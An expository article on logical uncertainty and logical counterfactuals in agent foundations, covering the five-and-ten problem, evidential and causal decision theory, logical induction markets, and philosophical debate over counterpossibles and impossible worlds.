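# Logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals as two problems for embedded agents

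## Background on agents that can reason about their own program

Logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals are concepts from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that mathematics or computation alone settles, such as the output of a program that nobody has finished running. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if such a fact were different, such as what would happen if a program that returns 4 returned 7 instead. Both matter most for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about. If such an agent is a program, its choice is the output of a computation. It can be uncertain about that output, and it may also have to consider what would follow from a different one.

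Much of the writing on logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals belongs to agent foundations, a field that tries to define mathematically what it means for an agent to pursue goals in a world it is part of. Many of the field's main texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in the United States, and the online forum LessWrong.

### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

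Textbook models of choice place the agent outside the thing it acts on. A function f takes an action and returns a score, and the agent chooses well by finding the action with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any particular game he knows what every sequence of presses would produce. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game.

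Emmy, the other character, is part of the world she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and she has no separate function to which she can give different actions as inputs, so it is hard to say what her other actions would have led to. Emmy is also smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate model of all of it. She has logical uncertainty because she is also too small to work out everything that follows from what she knows.

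The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so AIXI does not consider any world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic.

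### The agent and its world as two programs

We can reason exactly about Emmy's situation by reducing it to two programs. The agent is a deterministic program A(), which returns the same output, its action, every time it runs. The world is a deterministic program U() that runs A() as part of its computation and then returns a utility, a number measuring how well things went by the agent's standards. Slepnev (2010) set up the problem this way in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, calling the programs agent() and world(). U() can refer to A() because it contains A()'s code. A() can refer to U(), and to itself, by quining, a technique that lets a program construct a full copy of its own source code.

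The brackets in A() and U() are empty because neither program takes any input. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains that U()'s code alone therefore determines its output. Although U() runs A(), that call can be replaced with the code of A(), which makes U() one long program with nothing left for the agent to vary.

Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. One box holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Written as a program, the problem is U(), which runs A() twice, once to fill the boxes and once to determine the payout. Nesov then replaces the first run with a different program that returns the same output as A() but whose code need not resemble it. An agent that assumed it controlled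 only the visible run of A() would wrongly treat the prediction as fixed when considering different choices. Nesov concludes that the agent has to work out for itself how the world depends on its decision, and that specifying this dependence in the problem statement is harmful.

### One output, several actions to compare

The smallest case that brings out the difficulty is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The world pays out whatever the agent takes:

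```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent should obviously take the ten rather than the five, but it is hard to say why from the agent's own position. A() is deterministic, so it always returns the same one of the two numbers. Suppose it returns 10. Then "A() returns 5" is false in the way that a wrong sum is false, yet the case for taking the ten depends on comparing it with what the five would have brought. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the general problem is to construct an environment in which a deterministic part does something that it does not do, and no satisfactory theory yet explains how.

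Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, argues that a deterministic program can still have choices to compare. He imagines a simulated world in which a creature stands between fruit and a cliff. The program settles every event from the start, but a creature that considers both moves and picks the fruit will do better than one that moves at random or one that sits still because everything is already settled. The first creature never goes over the cliff, because it reasons about what would happen if it did. The argument seems right, but it shows only that reasoning about untaken actions can be useful, and leaves open which rules that reasoning should follow. Drescher acknowledges that he has no formal theory of the "would be if" relation his creature relies on.

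How much an agent needs such a relation depends on what it is trying to do. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, compares a maximiser, which wants the best action, with a satisficer, which wants any action that meets a threshold, such as a utility of at least 7. The satisficer takes an action once it has proved that the action meets the threshold, so it relies only on a claim about something that really happens. The maximiser needs a claim about every action, including those it doesn't take. The problem can remain even for realistic agents, which can seldom find the best action. Fallenstein describes an agent with modest aims that takes a fallback option unless it can prove that another option is better. This agent must still value the fallback in cases where it doesn't take it.

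People take the ten easily, though they may say something strange ("I'd have to be blind") when asked what would happen if they took the five. Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it is still unclear how to formalise the consequences of the action not taken, even when everything about the situation is known and the choice is trivial. They are not motivated by a worry that intelligent machines will be unable to choose between two banknotes.

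### Two ways to read "if the agent takes the five"

Slepnev's agents reason by proof. For each action a, they search for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", and then take the action with the highest u. Benson-Tilsen (2014) restates the model for an agent in a known, deterministic universe, with proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

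The "if" in these sentences is the material conditional of elementary logic. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Suppose again that A() returns 10. Then "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" is true, as one would hope, but so are "if A() = 5, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5, then U() = 1,000,000". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post about updateless decision theory (UDT), gives the example that if the agent had acted otherwise, Santa would have appeared. He calls such conditionals "silly" and admits that nobody can say exactly what separates them from the serious ones.

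By the principle of explosion, any statement follows from a contradiction. If an agent has proved that A() does not return 5, then assuming that it does creates a contradiction, from which the agent can deduce any payoff. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, may even lead an agent to prove a silly conditional and act on it.

Probability offers another way to read the "if". The conditional probability of B given A is

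P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

that is, the share of the probability of A that falls on cases where B holds too. The formula has no value when P(A) is zero. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. With conditional probabilities as the weights, for an action a this comes to

EU(a) = the sum, over all utilities u, of u × P(U() = u given A() = a).

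An agent that has read the code of U() but has not finished deliberating might give probability 0.8 to "A() returns 10" and 0.2 to "A() returns 5". It knows that U() returns whatever A() returns, so the probability that both return 5 is also 0.2. The probability that U() = 5 given A() = 5 is therefore 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, and the expected utility of taking the five is 5. The expected utility of taking the ten is likewise 10, so the agent takes the ten. The material conditional works much worse here. "If A() = 5, then U() = 0" is true whenever A() returns 10, so the agent must give it probability 0.8, even though the probability that U() = 0 given A() = 5 is 0.

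These numbers assume that an agent can be unsure of its own output. Standard probability theory idealises reasoners as logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own code would assign probability 1 to one of the two outputs. Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 therefore require an account of probabilities for logical sentences.

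### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent ranks actions by expected utility conditional on taking them, as in the formula above. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment writes that on this theory an option is worth choosing because of its evidential connections to the possible outcomes. Anything the action would be evidence of counts for or against the action, even if the action would not cause it.

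Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an action only by what it believes the action would cause. Soares and Fallenstein make this exact with a common method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The method is to draw the world as a graph of causes and effects, cut the links into the node for the agent's action, set that node to the action being evaluated, and trace the results forward.

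EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, the agent expects $1,000,000 conditional on taking only the closed box and $1,000 conditional on taking both, so an agent that follows EDT takes one box. An agent that follows CDT reasons that its act cannot change what is already in the closed box. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so it takes both. Philosophers disagree about which answer is rational. Kment holds that Newcomb cases support CDT and that other cases, due to Arif Ahmed, support EDT, and he builds an account that uses each theory for the kind of case that supports it. Soares and Fallenstein count the causal answer as a failure because agents that choose it earn little in a class of problems where an agent could have earned a lot.

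Soares and Fallenstein also object to how CDT treats agents that are programs. An accurate model of the world would have no single node for "the agent's action", only many transistors whose joint behaviour amounts to one. And if the same program runs in two places, setting the action in one place leaves the other unchanged, so the agent weighs its options by imagining that one program returns two different outputs, which is impossible. To avoid this, Soares and Fallenstein propose varying the output of the decision algorithm itself, wherever it runs. This is a logical counterfactual, and they concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to formalise one. EDT needs only probabilities, not logical counterfactuals, provided that no available action has probability zero.

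### The question

That proviso seems easier to meet if we don't assume the agent is logically omniscient. Nesov observes that an agent normally does not know its decision before making it, even though the world's program already takes that decision into account. While A() is still computing, the agent can assign some probability to each possible output, so the expected utility of every action is defined. On this view, the agent never has to suppose anything it considers impossible.

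Demski and Garrabrant doubt that giving up logical omniscience would solve the problem. They write that omniscience forces the problem on an agent that knows its own code, but that an agent without it may run into the same problem. In their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein list logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals as separate open problems, and add that a theory of the first seems necessary for a good theory of counterfactual reasoning. This leaves open whether an agent with sensible probabilities for "A() returns 5" and "A() returns 10" can rank the two bills by conditioning alone, or also needs a rule for supposing that its program returns something it does not return.

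## Logical uncertainty

An agent can use conditional probability to choose between the five and the ten only if it has sensible probabilities for its own output. That output is a logical fact, and thinking alone can remove uncertainty about a logical fact, but not about tomorrow's weather. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see or because the computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and they haven't done the calculation. They could resolve only the second uncertainty by arithmetic, without observing anything.

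Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a ball dropped into a box with two exit chutes. Inside the box, an absurdly complicated Rube Goldberg machine determines which chute the ball leaves by. Ordinary probability theory works well when an onlooker doesn't know which machine the box contains. But an onlooker could also know every ramp and lever and still not know where the ball will come out, because the mechanism is too complicated to trace. An agent that has read its own source code is similarly uncertain about its output until it finishes running.

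### Why ordinary probability excludes it

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). Let S be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that S is true. S is then a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be at least as sure of S as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means giving S probability 1. If S is false, the same argument applies to "not S", and S gets probability 0. The reasoner can't assign any value in between, however hard the digit is to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

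The Dutch book argument, a standard defence of the probability laws, makes the difficulty worse. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that a reasoner avoids Dutch books only by obeying the laws. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is too strict, because a bookmaker can beat a reasoner just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. If I give probability 0.5 to a digit being odd, anyone who has calculated the digit can take the winning side of my bet. My loss hardly shows that I am irrational, since the bookmaker won by doing arithmetic that I hadn't done.

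Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in 1967. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he required P(A) to be at most P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B, and he weakened the betting test to match. This allows a reasoner to be unsure about a digit of pi but doesn't determine how unsure to be, since probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 are equally acceptable before the proof arrives. An agent choosing between banknotes needs more guidance. The problem also arises outside mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein cite the philosopher Haim Gaifman, writing in 2004, for the view that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

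### Coherence, and coherence so far

Gaifman had also supplied, in 1964, the usual definition of what a bounded reasoner is trying to approximate. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it contains either that sentence or its negation, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it corresponds to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. The probability of a sentence is then the total probability of the theories that contain it. When the reasoner accepts some background axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, coherence amounts to three conditions:

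- every sentence that the axioms prove has probability 1;
- every sentence that they refute has probability 0;
- if the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities.

Coherence permits uncertainty only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The output of a program that finishes running is never uncertain in this sense. If A() returns 10, a record of its computation can serve as a proof that it does. Every complete, consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic then contains "A() = 10", so a coherent reasoner gives the sentence probability 1. Coherence therefore still requires an embedded agent to be logically omniscient about its own action.

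Soares and Fallenstein describe what a bounded reasoner can do instead. It can treat any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far as possible, and discard an assignment when it finds a contradiction. Suppose the agent is considering the sentences "A() = 5" and "A() = 10". It starts with four possible assignments. When it proves that a program can't return two different numbers, it discards the assignment that makes both sentences true. When it proves that its code can return only 5 or 10, it discards the one that makes both false. The other two remain until the agent works out which number A() returns. One of them is contradictory, but the contradiction may be as hard to find as the output. So while the agent is uncertain about its action, it gives some probability to an assignment that is impossible.

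The hard part is deciding how much probability each surviving assignment should get. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive distribution in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in the same year that no computation can even approximate it. A much easier goal is a computable method that, given unlimited time, assigns probability 1 to all the provable sentences and to no others. Such a method can give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. This is useless to an agent that has to act before the proof is found. Requiring probabilities to be coherent in the limit, meaning after unlimited time, is not enough either, because a useful theory has to constrain probabilities before the answer is known. A method could meet that requirement and still give probability 1 to both "this program returns 0" and "this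 program returns 1" until the program finished.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues replace de Finetti's all-knowing bookmaker with one that has limited computing power. Their theory, logical induction, starts with a deductive process, a slow but reliable source of proved sentences. By day n, meaning step n of the process, it has produced a finite set of sentences D_n, and it never withdraws any. In their main example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

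Each day, the reasoner also sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. If P_n(S) = 0.75, then on day n anyone may buy or sell a share in S for 75 cents. The share is worth $1 if S is true and nothing if S is false. The price is the reasoner's probability for S, and the sequence of daily price lists is called a market.

A trader is a rule for betting against the market. It produces an order for each day, such as "buy three shares of S and sell two of T", which may depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. For example, one trader compares the prices of S and "not not S", then buys the cheaper one and sells the other. The standard considers only efficient traders, meaning those whose time to produce the order for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. This restriction makes the standard achievable. An efficient trader can use only what it has had time to compute,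 whereas the bookmaker in the classical argument could know any logical fact.

Orders must also vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. The reason is that some sentences refer to their own prices, such as one that amounts to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

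A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it could lose but no limit to how much it could gain. To make this exact, let W be an assignment of truth values that agrees with D_n and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This is a precise version of an assignment that looks consistent so far. Let T_i be the trade made on day i, including the cash paid or received. The trader exploits the market if the set of all values

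W(T_1 + T_2 + ... + T_n), for every day n and every such W,

is bounded below but not above. Suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t × 50 cents. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so its profits grow without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares of S at 20 cents and ten of T at 30 cents, spending $5. If the deductive process then produces "S or T", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment of truth values, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if neither S nor T is provable. Market prices therefore have to reflect the logical relations between sentences as well as the eventual truth of each one.

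A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction lists copies of every efficient trader, each with a budget that limits its losses, and combines them into one trader, giving less weight to copies later in the list. Each day the algorithm works out how the combined trader would respond to any possible prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices leave this trader almost nothing to gain, and the algorithm searches for them. The combined trader can then make at most 2^(-n) dollars on day n, so its total gains never exceed a dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

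### What the criterion guarantees

Most proofs about logical inductors show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the defect, which would contradict the logical induction criterion.

The price of every sentence must converge, because if it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. Uncertainty about the output of a program that finishes eventually disappears, but a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic assigns the consistency of arithmetic a limiting probability below 1, although it eventually assigns a high probability to the failure of any particular long search for a contradiction.

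The theorems about prices before a proof is found are more useful to an agent. Take a sequence of true sentences S_1, S_2, S_3, ... that are quick to write down but increasingly slow to prove. The first proof might take one day, the second 10 and the third 100. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(S_n), the market's price for the nth sentence on the nth day, still approaches 1. From some day onwards, each sentence's price is therefore close to 1 by its own day, even though the wait for its proof may keep growing. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them, even when he couldn't prove the later ones.

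The paper's main example of this is a slow program that always returns 0, 1 or 2, though there is no general proof that it does. For each input n, the market learns to assign high probability by day n to the output being one of these three, without running the program. It also learns that exactly one of the three is correct, so their probabilities add up to nearly 1 even while it is very uncertain which one is correct. If an error message from another program always implies that the output will be 0, the market learns that too, and its probability for 0 becomes at least as high as its probability for the error message, apart from a discrepancy that vanishes over time.

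Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient trader could find. For digits of pi too far out for anyone to predict, the probability of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%. Most people would give the same answer, but Hacking's relaxed law does not require it. The theorem assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common.

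A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. If on each day n its probability for some sentence lies between two given bounds, and not too close to either, it learns to be nearly certain of that on the same day. This self-knowledge does not lead to paradox, even for a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability on day n is below 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that over a sequence of such sentences the probabilities approach 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by betting on which side of 80% they will fall.

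A logical inductor's probability for a sentence comes to match its expectation of its later probability for that sentence, but a reasoner could meet this condition while completely distrusting its later probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner who assigns 0.5 to a sentence and is sure that its later self will assign 0 if the sentence is true and 1 if it is false, so that the expected later probability is also 0.5. The paper therefore states a stronger result. Roughly, given that it will later assign a sentence more than probability p, a logical inductor now assigns it at least about p. This holds only when the information about the later probability is slightly imprecise. If a sentence is true exactly when its later probability is below p, then a reasoner who knows for certain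 that the probability will be above p should conclude that the sentence is false.

All of these guarantees are asymptotic. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a market learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that the error on day n shrinks towards zero as n grows. They put no bound on how many days pass before it becomes small. A logical inductor would even remain one if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because the criterion concerns profits over an unlimited future. This is a serious limitation for decision theory, because an agent must make each choice on a particular day.

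### The sentence "A() = 10"

Suppose A() returns 10, but only after a long computation. Eventually the deductive process produces a proof of "A() = 10". From then on, every assignment that still looks consistent makes the sentence true, so buying a share for less than a dollar guarantees a profit. The price of "A() = 10" must therefore converge to 1, and the price of "A() = 5" to 0, but the criterion doesn't require either price to be exactly right on the day the proof appears.

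Before that day, the criterion does not constrain the price of this sentence, because a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days, and only finitely many days come before the proof. To get a guarantee about the earlier period, we have to make the sentence part of an infinite sequence. For example, an agent might face the five-and-ten problem again and again, with a program A_n() for the nth round. The programs are quick to write down but take longer and longer to run. The market's prices by day n then depend on how the agent behaves over the whole sequence.

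Suppose first that every A_n() correctly returns 10. Then "A_1() = 10", "A_2() = 10" and so on are all theorems, and the market learns the pattern. On day n, its probability for "A_n() = 10" approaches 1, perhaps long before anyone could finish running A_n(), and its probability for "A_n() = 5" approaches 0. An agent that reliably takes the ten will therefore lose nearly all its uncertainty about doing so before it finishes deliberating. This poses a difficulty for the proposal that an agent can compare actions just by being uncertain about its own output, because conditional probabilities require a condition with probability above zero.

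The proposal works better when the agent is less predictable. Suppose A_n() returns 10 in 80% of rounds and 5 in the rest, in an order that no efficient method can predict. Then the probabilities approach 0.8 and 0.2, the values assumed in the earlier five-and-ten calculation. If the world's program U_n() provably pays out whatever A_n() returns, then "A_n() = 5" is equivalent to "A_n() = 5 and U_n() = 5", and the market eventually assigns the two sentences nearly equal probabilities. In the long run, conditioning therefore gives both bills their correct values, as it did in that calculation.

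An agent might also look up the market's prediction and defy it. Let A_n() return 10 if the day-n price of "A_n() = 10" is below 50 cents, and 5 otherwise. This sentence is a version of the paradoxical sentence about its own price, and its probability approaches 0.5. The prediction is still as good as any efficient method could make it, even though the agent's choice depends on it.

### What logical induction leaves open

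Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution. They point out that, besides converging slowly, their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and "is not a decision-making algorithm", meaning that it doesn't select which logical facts to work on. An agent facing a deadline should use its computing time on the few logical facts that bear on its choice and stop once the best action is clear, whereas their algorithm keeps assigning probabilities to more sentences. The agent would also need a separate rule for turning probabilities into actions, and evidential decision theory is only one candidate.

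Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities, meaning what would be true if something impossible were true. Mathematicians can often answer such questions sensibly. If asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they may reply that some elliptic curves would not be modular, which reflects how the theorem was proved, instead of saying that everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues also count as counterpossible the question of what would happen if a deterministic algorithm had a different output. An agent asks this kind of question when it considers an action it doesn't take.

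Conditional prices may not answer this question. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor, which treats the sentence as an extra axiom. But they describe conditioning as safe for sentences that are consistent with the background theory. If A() returns 10, "A() = 5" contradicts that theory, whether or not the agent has noticed yet. The agent can compute prices conditional on "A() = 5" as long as the sentence has a positive price, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that these prices describe what would happen if the agent took the five.

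## Logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual concerns what would have happened if a computation had returned a different result. This differs from conditioning on "A() = 5", where an agent works out what to expect if it learns that A() returns 5. It also differs from asking what would follow if a faulty computer printed the wrong number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised August 2025) uses two sentences about the Kennedy assassination to show how counterfactuals differ from other conditionals. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is about what actually happened, and it is true because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual. As far as we know, it is false, because Oswald acted alone. We can sensibly assert or deny it even when we are certain that Oswald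 was the killer.

The same difference arises with programs. Suppose that A() returns 1, that B(), an unrelated program, returns 0, and that a reliable log records only that at least one of them returned 1. For someone who has seen only the log, the probability that B() returned 1 given that A() returned 0 is 1. But if A() had returned 0, B() would still have returned 0, and the log would have been different. The material conditional doesn't capture this counterfactual either, since "if A() = 0, then B() = 1" and "if A() = 0, then B() = 0" are both true simply because A() returns 1.

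### A program that always returns Low

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a program, const Low, whose code only returns Low. Its environment gives a reward of 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Anyone who reads the code knows that it returns Low, but can still ask what reward it would have received for returning High. The answer is surely 3. Conditional probability can't give this answer, because a reader who understands the code assigns probability zero to "const Low returns High".

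Searching for proofs does give an answer, but an unreliable one. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that, like Slepnev's agents, looks for proofs that link options to payoffs. It tries the payoffs from best to worst and recommends the first option for which it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic. For const Low, it starts with the payoff of 3. Peano arithmetic proves that const Low does not return Med, so by the principle of explosion it also proves "if const Low returns Med, the payoff is 3". The procedure therefore recommends Med if it checks Med before High. If it checks High first, it gets the right answer, but only by luck, since Peano arithmetic also proves that the payoff of High would be 2 and that it would be 1.

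The procedure does better when it evaluates itself. If arithmetic proves only truths, the procedure can't choose an option because of a proof that it won't choose it, since the proof's conclusion would then be false. This safeguard depends on the procedure acting on the proofs it finds, so it doesn't apply to Const Low, which returns Low whatever anyone proves. An agent could therefore use this method to choose well for itself and still lack a correct general account of what would have happened otherwise.

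Making the program more complex than const Low does not remove the difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein raise the possibility that const Low is too simple to have alternatives, asking whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. But a program might weigh its options for an hour before returning Low, and if that output is provable in arithmetic, the search can go wrong in the same way.

### Either problem without the other

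Logical uncertainty depends on whether a reasoner knows an output. The problem of logical counterfactuals depends on whether the reasoner asks what a different output would have led to. The two can vary independently:

| | No question about a different output | A question about a different output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output unknown** | A mathematician estimates the chance that a distant digit of pi is odd. | An agent that is still deliberating asks what the five would bring and what the ten would bring. |
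| **Output known** | A reader of const Low notes that it returns Low. | A reader of const Low asks what it would have earned by returning High. |

The mathematician needs probabilities for logical facts but does not need to suppose that any digit differs from its actual value. The reader who asks about High has no uncertainty about the program.

A chess program provides a less artificial example. Someone who has worked out that the program will move its knight can still ask what would happen if it moved its queen. The rules of chess determine the position after either move, so the analyst can treat the move as an input, as Alexei treats the buttons on his controller. The question becomes harder if the opponent has studied the program's code and set a trap for the knight, because the rules don't determine whether the trap would still be there if the program moved its queen.

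One reply is that counterfactuals make no sense without uncertainty. If a reasoner knew every logical fact, supposing that the program moved its queen would contradict something the reasoner knew, and any statement would then follow. On this view, the reasoner must be limited either in how many deductions it makes or in how certain it is of its logical beliefs.

The reply is right that nobody can keep every belief, add a contrary supposition, draw every consequence and still get a useful answer. But the reasoner can be certain of the output and still leave that knowledge out, just as the chess analyst leaves out their certain knowledge about the knight while considering the queen. Limiting the number of deductions is not enough, because the limit does not determine which knowledge to leave out. With const Low, the reasoner can reach a contradiction after reading one line of code.

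### Are all impossible suppositions alike?

On the usual view of mathematics, a false claim about the output of a fixed program could not have been true. A logical counterfactual about an action the agent does not take is therefore a counterpossible, which is a counterfactual whose antecedent (the "if" part) is impossible.

The standard theory of counterfactuals goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. To evaluate "if it hadn't snowed, the train would have been on time", we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which it didn't snow. The counterfactual is true if the train is on time in all of them. If the antecedent is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the counterfactual is trivially true. Kocurek's 2021 survey *Counterpossibles* compares this to an office without zebras, where it is trivially true that all the zebras in the office are wearing pants.

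The standard theory therefore makes every counterpossible true, a view known as vacuism. If A() returns 10, then "if A() had returned 5, U() would have returned 5" is true, but so is "if A() had returned 5, U() would have returned 0". An agent that relied on such counterfactuals would do no better than one that relied on material conditionals.

Most people judge some counterpossibles true and others false. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) uses a pair of examples credited to the philosopher Daniel Nolan. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes could not have squared the circle, because nobody can. Still, it seems false that if he had secretly done so, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and true that they would not have cared, because they wouldn't have known.

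In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson defends the standard theory. He argues that the truth of a counterfactual should depend only on which possible worlds its antecedent is true in, and which of those its consequent (the "then" part) is also true in. The antecedent of a counterpossible is true in no possible world, so the choice of consequent makes no difference, and counterpossibles are either all true or all false. He concludes that they are all true, because "if A were true, A would be true" should always be true, even when A is impossible.

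Williamson also develops a short argument by Lewis about contradictory antecedents. When we reason from a supposition, we accept the supposition and whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a contradiction, so everything would be the case if a contradiction were true. To reject this conclusion, we would have to give up ordinary deduction under some suppositions. Williamson doubts that speakers would have come to use a conditional that behaves so differently in the rare cases where its antecedent is impossible.

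Williamson explains our contrary judgements as mistakes. "Every golden mountain is a valley" sounds false, but is true on the standard account because there are no golden mountains. According to Kocurek's survey, Williamson thinks we also follow a rule of thumb of rejecting any counterfactual with the same antecedent as one we already accept but an incompatible consequent. The rule works when the antecedent is possible but misleads us when it is impossible, as in the Hobbes example.

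Williamson adds that counterpossibles can be informative even if they are all true. Someone who wonders whether Plato and Socrates were the same man could learn that they were not from being told that, if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. This is a good defence of vacuism as a theory of language, but little help to an agent. An agent told that "if A() had returned 5, 2 + 2 would have been 5" could learn that it won't take the five, but not what would have happened if it had.

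### Impossible worlds

Berto and colleagues reject vacuism by adding impossible worlds, which represent ways things could not have been. In their model, the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" hold at every possible world, but at an impossible world any sentence may be true or false independently of the others. Each supposition picks out worlds that are like the starting world except that the supposition holds there, and a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at all of them. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the sick children would have cared" can then be false, because the children don't care in the worlds where Hobbes squares the circle.

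This model blocks Lewis's argument because a sentence can be true at an impossible world without all its logical consequences being true there. Berto and colleagues accept this departure from the usual logic because they reject the claim that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. They can limit the departure with a rule that a possible supposition picks out only possible worlds, which preserves ordinary reasoning about possible suppositions.

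Berto and colleagues also disagree with Williamson about whether we may replace one name with another for the same thing in a counterfactual. For example, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus. Williamson holds that ordinary counterfactuals are about things and not about how we describe them, so exchanging the names should not change whether a counterfactual is true. Berto and colleagues allow it to do so when the supposition is impossible. The disagreement matters for agents that reason about their own actions. If A() returns 10, then "A()" and "10" stand for the same number, and free replacement would turn "if A() were 5" into "if 10 were 5", which is a supposition about arithmetic and not about a choice.

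Impossible worlds can represent the counterfactuals an agent needs, but they don't determine which of those counterfactuals are true. Among the impossible worlds where A() returns 5, U() returns 5 in some and 0 in others, so the agent needs a way to tell which are more like the actual world. The philosophers Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed counting the sentences in each world that conflict with the relevant background facts, and breaking ties by how many obvious implications each world preserves. Williamson objects that counting is unlikely to give a useful measure when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences.

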